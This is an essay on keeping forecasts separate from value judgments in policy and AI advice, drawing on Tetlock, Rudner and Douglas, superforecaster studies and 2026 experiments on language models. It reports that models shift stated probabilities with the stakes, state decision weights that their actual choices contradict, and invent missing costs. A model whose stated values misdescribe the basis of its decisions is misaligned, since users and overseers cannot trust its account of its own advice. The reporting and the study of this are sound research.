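Suppose two officials accept the same forecasts for two ways of handling an influenza epidemic. Policy A will prevent 30 deaths and close schools for eight weeks, while Policy B will prevent 20 deaths and close them for two. A is better only if ten more deaths would be worse than six more weeks of closure. The officials can still disagree about which is worse, and nothing that happens afterwards will show which of them was right.

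The forecasts make the disagreement more precise. Ten deaths divided by six weeks is about 1.7, so an official who thinks a week of closed schools is as bad as one death should choose A, and an official who thinks it is as bad as three deaths should choose B.

### Keeping the two jobs apart

In practice people often mix the two questions and blame the forecasters for both. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how US intelligence agencies were criticized for failing to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for overconfidence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. An agency that has just missed a threat can start issuing warnings on weaker evidence, then go back to waiting for stronger evidence after a false alarm. Neither change makes its analysts better at telling real threats from imaginary ones. Tetlock and Mellers call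 this cycle "accountability ping-pong".

Vague phrases such as "quite possible" make it easy to suspect that politics influenced an analyst's estimate. According to Tetlock and Mellers, liberals often suspect conservative analysts of inflating the chance that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, while conservatives suspect liberal analysts of playing down nuclear progress in Iran and North Korea.

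They propose the division of labour that Tetlock later defended against Taleb. Analysts give numerical probabilities, which are scored in a value-neutral way to catch anyone who exaggerates a threat to get attention, and politicians decide how many false alarms to accept. If a vice president believes that even a 1% chance of a hidden weapons programme justifies action, he can argue for that in public, but he shouldn't press the analysts for a higher number.

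Tetlock and Mellers expect politicians to dislike this arrangement. Few would admit to accepting any chance of missing a radiological bomb, but accepting no misses means accepting any number of false alarms. Politicians are safer leaving the trade-off unstated and blaming the analysts later. An official who asks an AI system "Should we close the schools?" can avoid responsibility in the same way, because the system then has to supply the weights as well as the forecasts.

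Robin Hanson's proposal to vote on values and bet on beliefs would build the separation into government. Elected representatives would define a numerical measure of national welfare. Traders would bet on how high it would be with and without a proposed policy, and the policy would become law if the market expected it to raise the measure. In the school example, voters would decide how many deaths are as bad as a week of closure. If they chose one, A would score 30 − 8 = 22 and B 20 − 2 = 18. If they chose two, A would score 30 − 16 = 14 and B 20 − 4 = 16.

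This gives experts no extra say over values, and it lets voters choose goals without understanding epidemics. But someone still has to decide how to combine the votes. Suppose one voter thinks a week of closure is as bad as 0.5 deaths, another says 1, and a third says 6. Two of the three should prefer A, but the average of their answers is 2.5, which favours B. Before voters know which policies will come up, the measure also has to include everything they care about. If it leaves out children's loneliness, traders have no reason to consider it.

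### Can an expert avoid value judgments?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments themselves. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we would demand much better evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where "inductive risk" is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

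Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He added that a single verdict couldn't suit everyone, since the evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is safe might be good enough for treating animals but not children. A forecasting test follows Jeffrey's advice. The forecaster reports a probability, such as 98%, and each user compares it with her own cost-loss threshold.

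Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that 98% is the right figure, and she could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that having a credence of 98% isn't the same as accepting a hypothesis about the number. That seems correct, but it doesn't explain how the scientist should reach the number.

Heather Douglas argued this point in 2000, using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examining the same rat liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Suppose that out of 50 rats, 12 clearly have tumours and 6 are borderline. The tumour rate is 36% if the borderline cases count and 24% if they don't. Counting them makes regulators less likely to miss a real danger but more likely to raise a false alarm.

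A follower of Jeffrey could give each borderline slide its own probability, but nobody can put a probability on all of the hundreds of such choices an analyst makes, including which records to trust, which model to use and when to stop looking. Tetlock and Mellers also concede that perfect neutrality is impossible. They recommend that rival camps agree in advance on tests of their views, so that each camp can see that the analysts have considered its position fairly.

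How much this matters depends on how many forecasts resolve. Suppose a cautious forecaster reports 20% whenever the evidence supports 10%. This worsens her expected Brier score by 0.1² = 0.01 per question, and the 95% margin of error shrinks to that size only after about 140 independent questions. A tester could therefore detect her caution in weekly forecasts of hospital admissions for many towns, but not in forecasts of pandemics. Rudner's argument is strongest for rare disasters, where a forecaster has the most reason to be cautious and too few forecasts resolve for scoring to correct her.

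### Values in the resolution rules

Values can also enter through the definition of the event. In August 2020 the British government changed its main count of Covid-19 deaths to include only people who had died within 28 days of a positive test, and the national total fell by more than 5,000. The old rule for England had counted anyone who died at any time after a positive test, even someone who had recovered and was later killed in a road accident. The new rule left out people who took longer than 28 days to die of the disease. A forecaster can predict either count without judging which mistake is worse only because the people who wrote the rule have already made that judgment.

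The choice of what to count can matter more than the accuracy of the forecast. Suppose the 30 people saved by policy A would each live another 5 years, and the 20 saved by policy B would each live another 40. A then saves 150 years of life and B saves 800. An official who counts years of life would no longer see a trade-off, because B saves more years and closes schools for less time.

Some words, such as "humane" and "aggressive", both describe and judge. A question writer can replace "Will the farm treat its pigs humanely?" with "Will each pig have at least two square metres?" The new question can be resolved unambiguously, but its writer has taken a side on what humane treatment requires.

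### Tetlock's value adjustments

Tetlock's experts sometimes defended a failed forecast as the right mistake to make because, for instance, underestimating the chance of a war would have been far more dangerous than overestimating it. Tetlock tested this defence by recalculating the scores with value adjustments, which reduced the penalty for errors on the side that an expert considered safer. The adjustments narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes but did not put the hedgehogs ahead, so different priorities explained only some of the hedgehogs' poor scores.

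Such adjustments are useful for re-examining old forecasts, but they would be a poor way to reward new ones. Suppose a tester announces that underestimates will count three times as much as overestimates. A forecaster with a credence of 20% who reports p now expects a penalty of

3 × 0.2 × (1 − p)² + 0.8 × p²,

which is lowest when p is about 43%. The adjusted score is no longer proper, and it rewards the exaggeration that Tetlock and Mellers wanted to expose. They suggest offering politicians a choice of value-weighted scores while the analysts remain neutral. To do that safely, the tester would have to give more weight to the decision thresholds that matter most to the politicians, which keeps the score proper, instead of weighting the errors directly.

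### Goods with no common scale

The figure of 1.7 deaths per week depends on there being some rate at which we can trade deaths against schooling. No such rate exists if the two are incommensurable, which is the first difficulty on Johnson and colleagues' list.

Philosophers such as Joseph Raz have offered a test for such cases. Suppose an official has thought hard about A and B and finds neither better. If she thought they were exactly equal, shortening A's closure by one day should make her prefer A. If she still finds neither better after the change, she can't have been treating them as equal on a single scale. (She might also simply be unsure of her own rate, which is hard to tell apart from having none.)

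The best argument for using a rate anyway is that decisions made without one can be wasteful. Suppose a government closes schools for six weeks in one city to prevent ten deaths, but refuses to close them for three weeks in another city to prevent ten deaths. If it had closed only the second city's schools, it would have prevented the same number of deaths with three fewer weeks of closure. This is a strong reason for governments that make many similar decisions to use consistent weights, though it doesn't show what the weights should be.

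An adviser often needs only a range for the official's weights. If the official can say only that a week of closure is as bad as 0.5 to 1.2 deaths, A is better throughout that range. If her range is 1 to 3, it doesn't settle the choice, and the adviser should tell her so.

The adviser might also look for another option. Suppose a policy C would close schools for four weeks and prevent 28 deaths. It is better than both A and B if a week of closure is worse than half a death but less bad than four deaths. That covers the official's whole range, so she doesn't have to choose a rate. Willa does something similar when she persuades her quarrelling children to compromise. Johnson and colleagues suggest that she may be following a simple rule, "Prioritize family relationships", and that she would question it if one child were taking advantage of the other. A forecasting score doesn't reward thinking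 of policy C or noticing that a rule no longer fits.

### A procedure for AI advice

Someone who wants advice from an AI system can keep most of the values visible by splitting the work into four steps:

1. Give the system the evidence and ask for probabilities, without mentioning any action or payoff. Ask several times in separate conversations and average the answers.
2. Ask the people responsible for the decision for the weights, preferably before they see the forecasts, so that they can't choose weights to suit a policy they already favour.
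3. Combine the two with ordinary arithmetic that anyone can check, and report the weight at which the recommendation would change.
4. Return to the system with the same evidence but different stakes, and ask for the probabilities again. The recommendation may change, but the probabilities should stay the same.

Suppose a system forecasts a 30% chance that a school outbreak will spread. The school should close only when the chance is above 91% if an unnecessary closure is ten times as bad as a missed outbreak, but when it is above 9% if the reverse is true. A system that forecasts 30% in the first case and 55% in the second has adjusted its forecast for the stakes. A school that then applies the 9% threshold will count the harm of a missed outbreak twice.

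A shift of this kind can be reasonable, because stakes can carry information. If a prompt describes an expensive precaution, the system may reasonably guess that someone had reason to worry. The tester should therefore say that the costs were chosen at random.

### Do the stakes move the probability?

Experiments from 2026 suggest that they often do. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. They then asked again with a list of costs for a missed illness, a false alarm and a decision to defer. The table gives the typical difference between answers (the root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1):

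| Model | Same question repeated without costs | Costs added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The costs changed GPT-5's answers barely more than they ordinarily vary, but they changed Llama's a great deal. For every model except Llama, probabilities given alongside costs also left out more of the information revealed by the model's decisions than probabilities given alone. This supports asking for the probabilities alone.

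Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, ran a larger test on six small models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They turned records from 20 datasets into 200 written cases, such as a student who had failed every course and might drop out. For each case, they first asked each model five times for a probability based on the evidence alone. They then presented the same case as a decision, using five pairs of error costs and eight ways of describing them, and asked for a probability and an action together.

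Because models vary their answers anyway, the researchers calculated how large the average gap would be if the stakes had no effect:

√(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₂²/5),

where σ₁ is the random spread of the probabilities given with a decision and σ₂ is the spread of those given alone. If both spreads were 0.08, the expected gap would be 0.07. After removing this noise, the researchers found that the models' probabilities still moved by 0.16 to 0.24 when they answered directly. Asking them to reason step by step or showing them a worked example didn't reliably help, with shifts of 0.10 to 0.27. Between a quarter and a half of the direct decisions also contradicted the probability stated in the same answer.

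The researchers reduced the problem by fine-tuning each model to repeat the probability it had given from the evidence alone and to choose the action that followed from it. For models trained to answer directly, the shift fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. The shift was two to three times as large on subjects the model had not seen in training as on those it had. Because the training target was the model's own probability rather than the true answer, a model could learn to give answers that were consistent but wrong.

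These results don't show that larger stakes push probabilities up or down. The measure counts movement in either direction, and because it compares a prompt without costs to prompts with them, it would also pick up changes caused by the extra text alone. To find out whether a model exaggerates dangers, a tester should change only the size of the costs and record the direction of each shift.

The direction of a model's errors matters even when nobody mentions stakes. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether models favour good outcomes over bad ones in their probability judgments, and found a significant skew in all 16 models. GLM-4.7-flash and Llama 3.3-70B, for example, leaned towards good outcomes. The paper points out that ordinary calibration error can't reveal this skew because it ignores the direction of each mistake. An adviser that leaned towards good outcomes could pass the fourth step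 of the procedure, since its probabilities might be equally optimistic whatever the stakes.

A model can also pass by ignoring the stakes. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, the models that kept answering despite heavy penalties would have passed, because their stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100 points. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise calls frontier models "penalty-blind". The tester therefore has to check both that the stated probability stays the same and that the decision changes with the stakes.

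Working out the decision outside the model, as in the third step, helped those models a great deal. On very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, the ten models' own decisions scored between −0.52 and −0.86 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. When the researchers instead calculated from each model's stated confidence whether it should answer, the scores rose to between −0.46 and −0.004, still below the 0 that a model would have scored by always abstaining. The calculation was correct, but the models were so overconfident that it still had them answer too often.

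Splitting up the task may also improve models' choices about whether to answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models chose better when they faced that decision alone, or when the researchers separated answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value. It also cites studies in which how a prompt offered the option to abstain affected behaviour more than the size of the penalty did.

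### Whose weights does a model use?

A model's decisions imply weights even when nobody gives it any. In the medical experiments, Yamin, Tang and colleagues estimated these weights from the models' choices and compared them with the weights the models said they would use. Combined with the models' stated probabilities, the estimated weights matched 61% to 82% of their decisions, while the stated weights matched only 24% to 58%. The models often stated a higher weight on missed illnesses, relative to false alarms, than their decisions implied. An official therefore can't find out what values are behind a model's advice just by asking the model.

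Telling a model which weights to use usually moved its decisions in the right direction. But GPT-5's implied weights moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek R1's did so more often than GPT-5's at either reasoning level.

The researchers also found an effect in the opposite direction, with better facts changing the models' apparent values. When they gave models the true probability of illness, the models became more willing to make a diagnosis, as if the penalty for deferring had increased. This is another reason to do the third step with ordinary arithmetic instead of giving the probability back to the model and asking what to do.

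A careful adviser would notice when nobody has given it the weights it needs. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested this by removing one or both costs from half of their cases and adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length. In the student's case, they replaced the cost of unnecessary support with a statement that the support takes about 45 minutes. The right response to a case with a missing cost was to give a probability, name what was missing and decline to decide. Without special training or step-by-step reasoning, the models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Always answering that nothing was missing would have scored 50%. After training, the smallest Gemma model reached 85% and the others at least 93%. Small models can therefore learn to ask for weights instead of inventing them, at least when a decision has only two costs.

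## Whether good forecasters judge well in other ways

A forecasting score doesn't test whether an adviser would notice that nobody had supplied the weights, or think of a better policy than the ones on offer. It could still be a useful sign of those abilities if good forecasters usually have them. Most of the evidence on this is about people.

The best-studied good forecasters are the superforecasters, whom researchers picked each year from the top 2% of participants in the IARPA tournaments. Mellers and colleagues describe them as generalists from fields such as law, pharmacy and photography. They were more open-minded than the average forecaster, scored higher on intelligence tests, answered more questions and updated more often. They also had better *scope sensitivity*, meaning they adjusted a probability when a question covered a longer period or a larger area. They worked in teams that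 shared information and reviewed their mistakes.

Cleverness explains only a little of this. Across tournament forecasters, the correlation between accuracy and a standard intelligence test was 0.23.

### Two surveys of superforecasters

Mellers and colleagues ran two online surveys, six months apart, to test whether superforecasters were also better at other kinds of judgment. In the first, they compared 173 superforecasters with 75 regular forecasters from the same tournaments and 92 undergraduates. The second included 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates. Fifty-two superforecasters and 35 regular forecasters took both surveys.

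In one task, people read that an event was "likely", "doubtful" or "almost certain" and gave their best estimate of the probability the phrase meant, along with the lowest and highest it could plausibly mean. The researchers used the answers to measure *consistency*, which means treating similar cases alike, and *discrimination*, which here, unlike earlier, means treating different cases differently. Neither measure requires knowing whether the event happened.

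The results on consistency were mixed. People tend to read a "good chance" of cancer as more probable than a "good chance" of rain, and superforecasters showed this effect about as much as everyone else did. But they gave narrower ranges for what a phrase could mean. In the second survey, their range for "almost certain" averaged 20 percentage points, against 32 for regular forecasters and 39 for undergraduates. They also left a larger gap between "almost impossible" and "almost certain" in both surveys. A narrow range isn't obviously better judgment, though, because writers use "possible" loosely, and a reader who knows that should give it a wide range.

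The other tasks were puzzles about coherence, with right answers that follow from the rules of probability. The table shows how many people in each group got them right:

| Puzzle | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for two facts that can be compared | 41% | 36% | 32% |
| Choose the more informative medical test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Refuse a test that can't change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |
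| Bayes' theorem: HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Bayes' theorem: cookie jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Bayes' theorem: cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Bayes' theorem: breast cancer screening | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Bayes' theorem: die and urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |

The superforecasters' clearest advantage was on problems that call for Bayes' theorem. In the cookie problem, one jar has 30 plain cookies out of 40 and the other has 20 out of 40. Someone picks a jar at random and draws a plain cookie, so the chance that it came from the first jar is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5), or 60%. Superforecasters who got these problems wrong were usually about as far off as other people who got them wrong. More superforecasters knew or applied the theorem, but those who didn't showed little sign of having a better feel for the answer.

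The puzzle about refusing a test comes closest to measuring a skill that forecasting tournaments leave out, recognizing when information wouldn't change a decision. A patient has an 80% chance of one disease and a 20% chance of one of two others. A scan can tell the two others apart, but if she has the first disease, it is equally likely to come out positive or negative. The first disease remains the most likely whatever the scan shows, so the doctor will give the same treatment either way. Superforecasters recognized this far more often than undergraduates, but their lead over regular forecasters was not statistically significant.

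On the first puzzle in the table, none of the differences between groups was significant. Someone picking two facts at random would have been right a third of the time, so even the superforecasters' 41% was not much better than chance.

### How far the human link goes

Earlier studies mostly found weak links between coherence and accuracy. Mellers and colleagues cite half a dozen of them, along with two encouraging results. Among experienced golfers, accuracy at putting was closely related to a combined measure of consistency and discrimination. In other research, giving more weight to people who did well on coherence puzzles improved the accuracy of a group's average forecast by more than 30% in some cases.

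They suggest that the weak results came from studying people of similar skill. When they combined all the measures in each survey into one score, it correlated at 0.46 with being a superforecaster in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Correcting for measurement error raised these to 0.73 and 0.84 (the article's discussion gives the second as 0.82). They conclude that good judgment may be more of a single thing than psychologists had supposed.

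That conclusion is too strong for the data. Comparing the top 2% with everyone else produces a larger correlation than one would find among ordinary forecasters. Undergraduates also made up 55% of the comparison group in the first survey and 67% in the second. They were about 20 years old and had no degree, while the forecasters averaged 37 and all had degrees.

The correction may exaggerate how unified judgment is. It divides the correlation by the square root of the combined score's reliability, which measures how well the score's parts agree with one another. The published figures imply a low reliability in both surveys, about 0.40 in the first and 0.51 in the second. The correlations between consistency, discrimination and coherence averaged only 0.20. The correction treats this disagreement as noise, but the three should disagree if they are partly separate skills.

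Regular forecasters are the fairer comparison, and superforecasters beat them on all five Bayes problems. But the regular forecasters had worked alone and without training in probabilistic reasoning, while the superforecasters had worked in teams, so the gap might reflect these differences in experience. About half of the invited regular forecasters didn't respond, and neither did 31% of superforecasters in the first survey and 48% in the second, so the people who responded may have been the ones who like puzzles.

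The surveys support a link between accurate forecasting and careful reasoning about probability, at least in people. They provide almost no evidence about other aspects of judgment, because every puzzle defined the problem in advance and none involved a conflict of values. Respondents did not have to notice, for example, that the patient was asking about the wrong illness or would rather not be treated.

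Forecasters' written explanations give a closer view of how accurate forecasters reason. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model to check 55,463 explanations from the IARPA tournaments for sixty patterns, such as working out how often similar events had happened or reducing a complicated situation to one cause. A score that combined the patterns correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. It was better at identifying weak forecasters than the very best ones.

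Human raters did worse than the model. On the explanations that both rated, human ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with forecast accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the model's score. The human raters strongly favoured long explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. Fluency seems to mislead raters, as advocates of forecasting tests fear. The study also shows that an accurate record is some evidence of a sound process in people. But it validated its patterns by their link to accuracy, so it can't show that they help with anything else.

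### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

Researchers can test an AI system's coherence far more thoroughly than a person's, by asking it thousands of related questions in separate conversations. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight models this way against ten rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. One rule is that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. Another covers conditional forecasts. If a bill has a 50% chance of reaching a vote and a 60% chance of passing if it does, the chance of both must be 30%.

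They measured each violation by the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from it. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. For each party, a bettor can sell the model a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

More consistent models were usually more accurate. Over all ten rules, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Consistency was a better guide to accuracy than the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam, which had correlations of 0.38 and 0.55 with their Brier scores on the two sets of questions. But the correlation varied greatly between rules. It reached 0.92 for the rule about conditional forecasts and fell to −0.36 for the rule about opposites on questions written from news articles,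 where models that broke the rule more often tended to be more accurate.

These models are now old, but a test of newer ones found a similar pattern. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a share's last 60 daily returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. They calculated how far the stated probabilities were from the nearest consistent set. The largest change needed to reach that set averaged about 0.2 percentage points for the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and about 20 points for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Ranking the models by coherence and by Brier score gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.91.

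The result covers only share prices, and some of the newer models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would improve their accuracy. But an open model from August 2025 was more coherent than much newer ones, which suggests that coherence isn't just another measure of how advanced a model is.

In the same study, GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less coherent when the user added an irrelevant remark to the question, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" or a mention of having had coffee. Some remarks raised its incoherence about tenfold. This matters for an AI adviser because people often mention irrelevant things when they ask for advice. Giving the model the company's name and a news headline also made its answers less coherent, while asking about all 14 ranges in one message removed nearly all of the incoherence.

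A coherent model can still be wrong. For example, a model that answers 50% to every question satisfies the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy particular rules, but the adjustments did not reliably make it more accurate or more consistent on the other rules.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) warns that simple corrections can improve one forecast by making another worse. In the election example, both forecasts are 60%. If the true chances are 60% and 40%, cutting both forecasts to 50% makes them consistent and improves the second, but it makes the first, which was right, less accurate.

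Consistency checks are most useful for finding faults. Testers don't need to know the outcomes, so they can check forecasts about 2028 or later today. A model whose answers contradict one another must be wrong somewhere, but passing the checks is much weaker evidence of good judgment.

### Does training on forecasts improve anything else?

Researchers can train an AI model to forecast and see what else changes, whereas with people they can only observe which skills occur together. A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that tested whether such training improves a model's advice, and only one that measured its effects on tasks other than forecasting.

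In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 52,000 questions that other models had written from news articles. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to give those that earn a high reward. The reward combined a point for a correct answer with a version of the Brier score for the stated confidence. The trained model forecast better, and its calibration also improved on three tests that don't involve forecasting: a set of factual questions, a set of hard science questions and a broad exam.

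This transfer is real but narrow. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the model's confidence estimates became so inaccurate that it would have scored better by always stating zero. The Brier part of the reward therefore seems to have produced the calibration. Training on quiz questions with the same reward might have worked as well, but the study did not include that comparison. Its consistency results are also hard to interpret, because the main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures, while a table in the appendix gives 15% and 4% and shows the model getting worse at giving opposite outcomes probabilities that add up to 100%.

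Training a model on forecasting can also change how it reasons. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) reports that after this training a model scored 5.17 out of 6 on a checklist of good forecasting habits, up from 2.76. It started from past frequencies more often and revised its estimates step by step, without being told to. But the researchers looked for these habits only in answers to the same kind of forecasting question.

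Results from other subjects give no reason to assume that forecasting habits would carry over to other kinds of judgment. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on mathematics reliably improved performance in mathematics but had unpredictable effects on other tasks. After Qwen3 and Gemma 3 were trained on the same data, their scores moved in opposite directions on many of those tasks.

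### Research in place of judgment

There is also reason to think the human link won't carry over to AI. In his August 2026 essay, de Neufville writes that AI's judgment is generally worse than ours, since language models lack the sense of how things tend to go that people get from experience. But he now thinks judgment matters less in forecasting than he once believed. People often rely on it because the full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do that analysis, finishing in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, the agent built by Preseen, the company he works with, read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel.

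If he is right, the same score is weaker evidence of good judgment in a machine than in a person. Suppose that 30% of candidate advisers have good judgment. Among people, half of those with good judgment get a high forecasting score, and so do 5% of those without it. A person with a high score has an 81% chance of having good judgment (0.15/(0.15 + 0.035)). Among machines, suppose exhaustive research lets 90% of those with good judgment score highly, but also 60% of those without it. A high score then raises the chance of good judgment only from 30% to 39%. These figures are invented, but they show that the score can become less informative even though the forecasts are just as accurate.

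Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters made a similar point in a survey, complaining that the benchmark's questions suit machines.

Wang and colleagues found some independent support when they let eight models search for evidence. A model's gain from searching correlated weakly with how well it forecast without search (0.24) but strongly with the number of pages it read (0.83). Kimi K3 rose from 51.4 without search to 57.2 with it, on an index where always saying 50% earns 50. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a similar score, 57.5, while reading less than one page per question, because it started from 55.0. De Neufville's description therefore fits Kimi K3 much better than Claude.

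*Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model to search and forecast on about 2,100 questions. It scored 0.254 on the study's version of the Brier score, where lower is better, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. With 265 test questions, this shows at most that the two models forecast about equally well, and it would be surprising if the small model had also caught up with Claude at other kinds of judgment, such as advising a family about its farm. A related version without search or market prices also became much better calibrated, so better searching doesn't fully explain the improvement.

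Reaching accuracy through better research is arguably good judgment. Superforecasters were diligent too, and Daphne, the cardiologist in Johnson and colleagues' example, is wise because she asks a colleague who knows more about the patient. A researcher also has to decide what to look up, which source to trust and when to stop. A model that makes these decisions well is judging well, however fast it reads. Wang and colleagues saw models make them badly. Several relied on a specific launch date from social media instead of a newer official statement, and others applied a fact about one commemorative coin to a different one.

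This reply is right about deciding what to trust, but it doesn't show that the score is a sign of everything else. Choosing what to read takes judgment mainly when one can't read it all, and a system that can open a hundred pages per question has less need to choose. Research also helps only where somebody has written down the answer or something close to it. Willa couldn't look up how much she values her children's relationship compared with the money they are fighting over.

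### An experiment that could settle it

Comparing existing models wouldn't settle the matter, because the newest ones tend to be better at everything. A better experiment would start from one model and make four copies:

- one left as it is
- one trained on forecasting questions
- one trained on the same number of quiz questions, with the same reward for accurate confidence
- one trained to search for facts, without forecasting anything

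The researchers would repeat this with several starting models, since the same training affected Qwen3 and Gemma 3 so differently. They would also recruit superforecasters and regular forecasters of similar age, education and training in probability.

All of them would then do tasks that forecasting tournaments leave out. In some, the client asks the wrong question, and the case file contains evidence of the real problem. For example, a hospital asks about beds when its staff records show that it is short of nurses. In others, the adviser has to ask for a missing cost or pick which of five facts is worth paying for. The task writers can fix the answers to these in advance. The last group would be dilemmas like Willa's. Raters with different values would judge the advice without knowing who wrote it, and all answers would be the same length because raters favour long ones.

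The two sides should expect different results:

| Comparison | If judgment is largely one skill | If forecasting is a separate skill |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on forecasts against copy trained on quizzes | Forecasting copy does better on most tasks | Forecasting copy is better only at forecasting |
| Copy trained on forecasts against copy trained to search | Forecasting copy does better on most tasks | About equal on tasks with no outcome to predict |
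| Superforecasters against similar regular forecasters | Superforecasters do better, including on dilemmas | Superforecasters are better only at problems about probability |

De Neufville's argument also implies that, if exhaustive research is hiding differences in judgment, a model's forecasting score should be a better guide to how it does on the other tasks when search is limited. The researchers could test this by scoring many different models' forecasts twice, once with unlimited search and once with a limit of three pages per question.

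With 200 cases per copy and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two copies would be about ten percentage points, so the experiment could detect a large benefit but not a small one. The results might also differ between people and AI. If superforecasters did better on the dilemmas but the copy trained on forecasts did not, a hospital could sensibly prefer a human adviser with a good forecasting record, but it would still have to test an AI adviser on the work the adviser would do.
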